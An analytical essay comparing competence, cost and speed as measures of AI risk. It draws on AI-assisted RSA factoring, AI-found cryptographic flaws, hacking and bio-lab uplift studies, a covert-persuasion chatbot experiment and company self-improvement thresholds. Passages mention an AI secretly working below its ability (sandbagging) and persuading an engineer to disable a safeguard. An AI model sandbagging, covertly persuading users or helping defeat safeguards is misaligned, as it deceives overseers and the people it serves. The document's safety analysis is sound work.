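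One explanation is the cost of checking and repairing the work, which kept GPT-5's saving on office tasks to about 15% even though an attempt cost less than a dollar. This would help explain why computing firms use AI the most, since a program can test much of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more weight on the time organisations take to change their contracts, training and habits. Critics of AI benchmarks have a simpler explanation, that the models aren't as good at real jobs as they are at tests. No model met the standard for employees in Epoch AI's office trial, which supports this explanation.

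Profit may also be the wrong measure. If every firm in a market saves 15% and they all cut their prices to compete, customers get the benefit and profits stay the same. An employee who finishes early may keep the spare time. And McKinsey's 37% counts companies with any effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 10% would count the same in both years.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If slow organisations are the main obstacle, adoption should keep rising for years even if nobody releases a better model, and firms that reorganised early should already have large gains. If the models are the obstacle, even the most eager firms should have gained little. None of the three surveys' headline figures separates these firms from the rest. The flat 37% is some evidence that the models' competence wasn't holding most firms back, although firms may need a kind of competence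 that time horizons don't measure.

Cost per success explains these figures better than price per attempt, working speed or time horizon does, because it includes the cost of checking. But no measure of the AI system alone can account for the delay when a firm takes three years to change how it works.

Low profits from AI are reassuring mainly about harms that need wide adoption. No firm could buy the research version of Claude that proved that VP and VNP are different, so its abilities could not have affected anyone's sales or profits.

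### The factoring records of September 2026

Code-breaking gives a clearer test, because AI sometimes makes a known attack cheaper and sometimes finds a new one. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a much larger number. The company behind RSA published a list of such larger numbers in 1991 as a challenge. Anyone who finds the two primes can prove it by multiplying them.

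In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reported that this took about 2,700 core-years of computing, equal to one processor core running for 2,700 years, spread over tens of thousands of machines for a few months. The record then stood for six years, although a method for factoring larger numbers was already known. A member of the 2020 team told Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that factoring the next number, RSA-260, should take roughly three times as much computing and was "certainly feasible".

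Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. The company's Devin agents helped him adapt existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The calculation took two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and Lu estimated that he had made its most expensive stage about ten times cheaper. He stressed that this was good engineering rather than a new mathematical attack. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, on the Czech site Root.cz, summarizes Lu's account.

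Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic adapted existing software and used Claude and idle GPUs to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The computation took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which also estimates how much harder longer numbers would be to factor. The table combines the site's estimates with Lu's price of about $85 per GPU-day.

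| Length of the number | GPU-years | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 862 bits (RSA-260) | 13 | $414,000 |
| 896 bits (RSA-896) | 30 | $900,000 |
| 1,024 bits (older systems) | 900 | $28 million |
| 2,048 bits (current standard) | 1 trillion | $32 quadrillion |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and real costs would depend on the chips. A government or a large company could afford the $28 million for a 1,024-bit key, but a 2,048-bit key, at $32 quadrillion, would cost more than two centuries of the world's economic output. Bringing that down to about $300 million would take eight more tenfold savings like Lu's.

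Cost explains the September records well. People already knew how to do the calculation, and AI agents reduced the programming and computing it took. But cheaper computing would barely help an attacker break 2,048-bit keys, which would require a better method.

Some results are harder to classify. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to reduce the cost of attacks on 1,024-bit RSA. Keys of 2,048 bits and longer remained secure. The agents needed enough competence to find these methods, but the methods changed the cost of an attack.

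### The weaknesses announced in December

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that AI had found new weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company's researchers had discovered them separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for cryptography that should withstand quantum computers.

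The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if only a well-equipped state could currently use the weaknesses, but that is a guess.

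Competence is the best explanation here. Spies and criminals have had good reasons to look for such weaknesses for decades, and more computers running the old methods would not have revealed them. That two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, suggests that their models had reached a level at which such discoveries become feasible. One company alone might just have been lucky. There are two reasons for caution, though. Neither company has said how much computing it used, and an intelligence agency could have made the same discoveries earlier and kept quiet. (A British government mathematician invented a version of RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors, and the government kept it secret until 1997.)

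AI with this kind of competence can be fast and inexpensive to use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The model Claude Mythos Preview completed the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK was still a candidate for a standard, so the attack affected no system in use.

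That is also an example of a discovery helping defenders. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), thinks there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes. Organisations are already replacing their old cryptography, and AI can test the new methods before everyone depends on them. Green's argument assumes that AI won't break the replacements as well.

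So far, the December discoveries have affected the economy mostly by adding costs. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now intend to do so in the first half of 2027. The danger depends much more on a single success, because once somebody finds a weakness, everyone who learns the method can use it, even if they could not have found it themselves.

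### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and began an effort costing more than $100 million to secure the world's most important software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had been released without leading to a disaster.

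The lack of a disaster is weak evidence. If releasing a model carried a 5% chance of disaster, 19 releases out of 20 would go smoothly. The equal test scores are a better argument, so Epoch AI went through the public evidence on two abilities: finding flaws in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack.

On the second ability, Epoch AI concluded that the jump was real and large, putting Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5. The gain in finding flaws was unclear, according to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki. Reports of new flaws rose sharply after Anthropic's partners began using the model, but spending on the search rose sharply too. Suppose a team finds 100 flaws by spending $1 million on an old model, then 2,000 by spending $20 million on a new one. Each flaw costs $10,000 both times, so the new model may be no better. (It probably is somewhat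 better, because the easiest flaws usually turn up first.)

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported an improvement. It was greater on simulated attacks with many steps than on separate hacking puzzles, as the product-of-steps argument predicts. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

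In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox interprets the model as a "dangerous threshold effect". The evidence for a threshold looks mixed. Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, so other models would have reached its level anyway by about November. That is different from doing something no later model was on course to do. The seven months were still useful to defenders if they spent the time repairing their software.

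### Speed and the race to install repairs

When a software company publishes a repair, attackers learn that there was a flaw. Customers who install the repair before anyone has built an attack are safe, and the rest are exposed for

days exposed = days to install the repair − days to build an attack

Suppose attackers need 30 days to prepare an attack, and a hospital needs 45 days to install the repair that would stop it. Five of the hospital's days are technical work, and the other 40 are spent waiting for tests, approvals and a quiet night to restart the machines. The hospital is exposed for 15 days. Now suppose AI makes both sides work ten times faster. The attack is ready in three days, but the hospital still needs 40.5 because AI speeds up only the technical work. Its exposure rises to 37.5 days, even though both sides got the same help. A cloud company that installs repairs within two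 days is safe in both cases. To get back to 15 days of exposure, the hospital would have to finish in 18 days, which it can do only by changing how it tests and approves repairs.

Defenders can avoid this race by finding the flaws first. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They argued that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, but only for a limited time. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they benefit if customers see the threat as urgent. Intelligence agencies, which have less to gain commercially, had given a similar warning in June. In a joint statement, the agencies described the timeline as months rather than years, according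 to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

Even AI companies can be slow to react. OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

For known flaws, speed is the best guide to who gets hurt, and cost is the best guide to how many targets an attacker can afford to try. Competence matters most for flaws that nobody has found yet.

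### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons are one of the main examples of a catastrophe that might need only one success. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills involved. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

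Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. Apart from safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, nobody received instructions or help from a person, so participants had to work out what to do and which materials to ask for.

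Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, which was the main outcome measured, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Individual tasks showed no statistically significant difference either, although 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days earlier.

AI may still have helped, because with only nine people completing the sequence, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. The combined analysis came after the main result, so it is less convincing than one planned in advance, but it is better evidence than a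 comparison of four people with five.

If the factor of 1.4 applied to the whole sequence, about nine beginners in 100 would finish instead of nearly seven. That would disappoint a firm that wanted to train technicians, but a security official would worry more about the 40% increase in the number of people who could do the work. How much that increase matters depends on the rest of the plan, because the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and left out everything that makes a real weapon harder to produce than a harmless virus.

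Later models may do better than those in the trial. The 2025 models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got the genetic sequences and materials wrong when participants had to assemble DNA. Assembling DNA is partly desk work, at which later models are probably more accurate. They may not help as much with the manual skill it requires. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

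The choice of participants matters too. Somebody who needs help with only one step, like the experienced virologist in the case for competence, could gain far more from a model than a beginner who fails at several steps. The trial wasn't designed to measure this.

Competence fits these results best. Participants got access to AI for free, but most still did not succeed. Those who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

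### One strong conversation or eight weeks of hints

Two large experiments on persuasion come close to testing strength against quantity. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further opinions moved than after a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

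| Persuader | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI with no such limit | 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They still lost after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. They drew level only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, each taking about a minute and a half.

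Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. At human speed, it kept a little over half of its lead over ordinary people, so that part looks like competence. The rest came from longer, faster replies, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Earlier studies point towards content, because they found that the number of facts in the replies mattered more than tailoring the message to the reader or using a larger model, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

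The other experiment tested many small attempts at persuasion instead of one big one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported it in November 2026 in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They studied 3,160 people and had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

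If the covert effect kept growing at the same rate, it would take more than three years to match the effect of one open conversation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, which may not have been often. But it suggests that weeks of access to someone have little effect unless the system uses them to make a sustained case.

Competence and working speed therefore explain persuasion better than the number of weeks does. Cost matters once a persuader wants to reach many people. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for 14 minutes. Six AI replies of 294 words each come to roughly 2,400 tokens, which would cost about five cents at Opus 5.5's output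 price. A charity could save money even with an AI far less persuasive than a canvasser.

An election also adds up many small effects. A chatbot that most voters used could decide a close vote by shifting it 1 point. A catastrophe might instead depend on persuading one engineer to switch off a safeguard, and slightly influencing a million voters would not achieve that. We can't learn much about the engineer from either experiment, because the engineer would have been warned and would have a job to lose. The donation experiment comes closest, since its participants at least gave up some of their own money.

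## AI research and the thresholds in company safety rules

AI companies promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold, so they have to choose their measures in advance. Google and OpenAI each use competence for some dangers, the pace of events for others, and cost or expected harm for the rest, often in the same document. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold without crossing another's.

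### Misuse thresholds at Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for models that could lead to severe harm. A model reaches the level for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google uses the same phrase in its levels for hacking and manipulation.

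Officially this is a measure of expected harm, but Google mostly tests competence. It works out how a model could cause the harm, lists the smallest set of abilities the model would need, and checks whether the model has them. Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach, using risk estimates to decide where to set a capability threshold.

The phrase is ambiguous about whether "severe scale" describes the increase in expected harm or the disaster itself. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The expected harm rises by nine deaths a year, which may not sound severe, but a severe disaster has become ten times more likely. The second reading makes more sense, since a rare catastrophe would hardly ever count under the first. Google doesn't put a number on "severe", while OpenAI defines it as thousands of people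 dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Speed also affects how much protection Google recommends. It argues against very costly security for manipulative models partly because the harm would develop more slowly, giving society a chance to defend itself.

The previous version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) worded the misuse levels the same way. The 2026 version recommends somewhat stronger security and adds lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Two smaller edits are more relevant to how Google measures danger. Testers should now try to give a model enough inference compute, as well as suitable tools, because too little compute can hide much of what a model can do, as AISI found with hacking puzzles. Google also used to require extra precautions for "large scale" use of certain models inside the company, and now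 requires them for "high-risk" use. A handful of copies building Google's own security systems would count under the new wording but might not have counted under the old.

### OpenAI's two levels, and Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI won't release one without strong safeguards. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. In May 2026 the company added a document for new laws in California and the European Union, but it says the older framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

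OpenAI's two thresholds for hacking are based on different measures. A model meets the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. The concern here is the volume of existing kinds of attack, which is also the concern behind the case for measuring cost. The Critical threshold is based on competence. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. It would qualify whether each attack cost $100 or $1 million.

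Cost helps decide which dangers OpenAI tracks. A harm qualifies only if the same kind of attacker could not have caused it on the same scale and at the same cost with the tools of 2021. An old attack that became a thousand times cheaper could therefore count as new.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* made Astra the first model with that designation.

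Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. So it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

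This is strong evidence of competence, but it doesn't quite match the threshold. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and its two main examples are one browser and one operating system. The company seems to have judged, cautiously and probably rightly, that a model able to break into these could likely break into others.

The designation depended on what Astra could do, but the decision to release it also required a judgment about expected harm. OpenAI restricted who could use the most advanced hacking abilities. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, and the company has other filters and can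 close an attacker's account.

OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified good enough safeguards. This delayed parts of the work on Astra by several weeks. The company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation.

Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as reaching the lower threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

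### Why AI research combines the measures

For most dangers, one measure matters much more than the other two. All three matter for AI research, where the worry is that AI systems will build better AI systems, which will then do the same. Competence determines which parts of the research a system can take over, cost determines how many copies the company can run, and speed determines how soon they produce a successor. The successor may be more competent, cheaper and faster, so all three measures can change with every round.

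The definition of a "superhuman coder" in the AI 2027 scenario's forecasts combines cost, speed and competence. With such a system, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 engineers would gain the equivalent of 900,000 of its best. A system that coded equally well but was so expensive to run that the company could run only 100 copies would not qualify.

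Another definition, from an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, covers AI that could make machine-learning research 30 times faster for less than twice the marginal cost. A team that costs $10 million a year would cost less than $20 million and do 30 years' work in one year, so each result would cost less than a fifteenth as much as before. The definition is based on what the AI could do if it tried and if no safety precautions slowed it down, so a system that secretly worked below its ability would still count.

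The person who proposed this definition could imagine the economy having more than quadrupled by that point, or AI having raised output by less than 10% if there weren't enough chips to use it widely. In the second case, anyone relying on economic statistics would have almost no warning of a system that could transform AI research.

Neither definition guarantees that AI progress would become 30 or 900 times faster. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. They considered what would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, replaced every employee, which is also a 900-fold increase in labour. A main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably become the bottleneck, because the copies would have far more ideas to test with the same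 number of chips.

The copies might avoid some of this by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, but that takes research judgment, which the definition of a superhuman coder doesn't include.

### When each company's line is crossed

The 2026 version of Google's safety rules keeps the previous wording of its two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when Google has used it to develop AI and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

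OpenAI counts a model as High in self-improvement if it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it can produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time. Anthropic's threshold, as Cotra described it, is twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much.

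The table compares these thresholds in four invented situations.

| Situation | Anthropic, twice the pace | Google, acceleration | Google, automation | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI triples the pace of progress, but people still direct the research | Crossed | Probably crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| AI could replace any research team at ten times the cost, so nobody uses it | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed only if the AI is superhuman |
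| The cost falls to the same as the team's, and the company has just started using the AI | Not yet | Not yet | Crossed | Crossed only if the AI is superhuman |
| AI is better than any human researcher, but a shortage of chips keeps progress at its old pace | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed only if the cost is comparable | Crossed |

Google's cost condition makes the biggest difference in the second row. At the rates of price decline discussed earlier, a system that cost ten times as much as people would take 12 to 17 months to match their cost. Until then, the company would have a system that could do the work of any of its research teams but would not have reached the automation level.

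Including cost still makes sense because a company can't run huge numbers of copies of a system that expensive, so the system is less likely to start a runaway loop. Karnofsky, who argued from the number of copies, also thinks cost matters here. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, he sketched "tripwires", abilities that should trigger precautions agreed in advance, and one of them concerned cost-effectiveness. But a company in a close race might pay ten times the usual price for more research, especially if it can't hire any more good researchers.

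Under this condition, a system could also cross the threshold without changing. If AI researchers' pay doubled, a system that had cost twice as much as they did would then cost the same, and so would cross it.

The right budget for the comparison is also unclear. On the speedrun that METR used to test its expenditure horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 was better value than people up to about $3,300 and worse value above that. Somebody who compared them at $1,000 would conclude that the costs were comparable, but a research team spends millions. On this task at least, the models METR tested were still far from able to replace a team.

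### Criticism of OpenAI's fivefold test

OpenAI's test has drawn criticism for coming too late. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, dismisses the "superhuman" condition as useless for early warning, since by then the model would already be better at AI research than the best people. That leaves the speed condition. If "several months" means six, and the pace jumps to exactly five times normal and stays there, the company makes two and a half years of ordinary progress before it has to stop. (The post rounds this up to about three.)

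The delay would look worse if the pace rose steadily. If AI doubled the pace of progress every six months, starting from the 2024 pace, progress would reach twice the 2024 pace, roughly Anthropic's threshold, after six months. It would reach five times the 2024 pace eight months later and meet OpenAI's test perhaps six months after that. In the 14 months between the two thresholds, the company would have made almost six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

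The post also objects that nobody could tell whether a model had met the test. OpenAI doesn't define a generation of progress or explain how to compare one with another. Even the best-measured trend is uncertain. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long training methods take to double in efficiency, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

This second objection is a good one, but it weakens the first, because lowering the threshold gives more warning only if the measurements also get better. If new data showed that efficiency was now doubling every four months, that would be an acceleration of anywhere between 1.1 and 3.6 times, depending on the true earlier rate, so nobody could say whether it had crossed a twofold threshold. A fivefold acceleration would be much easier to detect.

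The post proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, its estimate of roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. It describes two months as somewhat arbitrary and treats having a definite number as more important. The hope in May was that this would leave about two years to prepare.

By November that looked optimistic. Two months is about 335 working hours. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in 11 months, around October 2027.

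The great advantage of a time horizon is that an outside group can measure it before research speeds up. But METR would need tasks lasting several months to measure a two-month horizon properly. A model could also succeed at long programming jobs and still be poor at choosing research questions, as the results on METR's evaluation-design task suggest. And if experiments were the bottleneck, progress might not speed up at all, in which case the company would have stopped too soon.

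The horizon seems better suited to giving an early warning, and the pace of progress to checking whether the warning was right. For example, a rule could require a company whose AI passed a two-month horizon to show outsiders that its research wasn't accelerating before it trained a larger model. That would be less strict than the halt the post calls for, but it wouldn't rely on one uncertain number.

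Two other complaints are about who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and what happens next. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked field that no outside group had evaluated. OpenAI has since announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The post also calls for outsiders to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Independent measurement matters most for self-improvement because the best evidence is inside the company. Google acknowledges that it may rely on information about its own progress as well as on tests.

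OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. It would have to announce this publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. So even a perfectly measured threshold may not stop a company that thinks it is racing its competitors.

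### Has AI made AI research faster?

AI now does much of the work at AI companies. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The article also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

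Use of coding agents also took off at OpenAI in 2026, as Willison (2026) notes in describing the company's account of its own research.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code too, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

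These findings are compatible, because a company can produce far more code without making faster progress. Suppose a researcher spends a quarter of the working week writing code and AI makes that part 45 times faster. The whole job then goes only about 32% faster, and less than that if the researcher has to wait for experiments. Some of the extra code may also be worth little, because when code takes almost no effort, people build tools and test ideas that once wouldn't have seemed worth the trouble.

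Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research Claude led is a better guide than its code figures, because it covers research as a whole. If that research took no human time and everything else went on as before, the company's staff could get through their work about 35% faster. To double the pace, Claude would have to lead half of the research. It would reach that share early in 2027 if its share kept rising by about four percentage points a month. These estimates are rough because Claude also helps with research that people lead, and some research matters much more than the rest.

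Progress can also get harder while AI is helping. Suppose each year's improvement takes twice as much research effort as the last. A company whose AI doubles its research effort every year would see steady progress, but without AI its progress would have slowed. A steady index like Google DeepMind's therefore can't show that AI contributed nothing.

This may explain a later remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could be a major cause of the gains even if they were no faster than before. The word "faster" in the headline suggests he may have meant that the gains had also sped up, or things may have changed since October. The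 October finding deserves more weight for now because the company compared its models with a trend, while his remark came with no measurements.

Google's acceleration level depends on the pace of progress, not on how much of the work AI does. AI could write every line of Google's code without reaching that level. The faster progress also has to result from using the model, so it wouldn't count if the pace doubled because Google had bought twice as many chips.

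### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI has published a measurement that shows progress speeding up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that really came first, p₂ to the second, and so on, then

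log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A perfect predictor would score zero. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the company's scores for several models. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token |
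|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Perplexity scores improved much more steeply in 2026. This supports the idea that AI progress is accelerating, but not that AI caused the acceleration, because larger training runs would also lower perplexity.

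Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. This is the best argument for his measure, because a hacking test can only warn about hacking, while developers might be able to use perplexity as a reason for caution before anyone knows what to look for. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

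To share a limit, companies would need to measure perplexity the same way. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with log-probabilities that add up to −1,000 for each. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.56. The second would seem to be far past Pachocki's next range although it is no better. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would solve this, but every company would also have to use the same text and keep it out of training, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts it almost perfectly.

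A more serious weakness is that perplexity describes only the first stage of building a model. According to overfeed.news, reasoning at length doesn't lower a model's perplexity but can let it solve much harder problems. A company could stay within an agreed limit and still make its systems more dangerous through better later training or a bigger budget for each task. It could also make a model a hundred times cheaper or faster without changing its perplexity.

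Perplexity looks like a better measure than the amount of computing used in training, which the European Union's rules rely on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure and quotes Tenobrus of METR, who isn't sure it is the right one for setting the pace of development. But Tenobrus thinks it is much better than computing alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. If a company learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, the model could fall below a computing limit, but its perplexity would be unchanged and a perplexity limit would still apply.

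In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI put the idea more broadly. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with the limits changing over time, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

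Downes is right that nobody has to stop under either principle until someone attaches a number to it. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 could provide one, but OpenAI has only described that range, not promised to stay out of it. Other developers would also have to publish their scores. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thanked OpenAI for sharing the information and said this was more than Anthropic had done.
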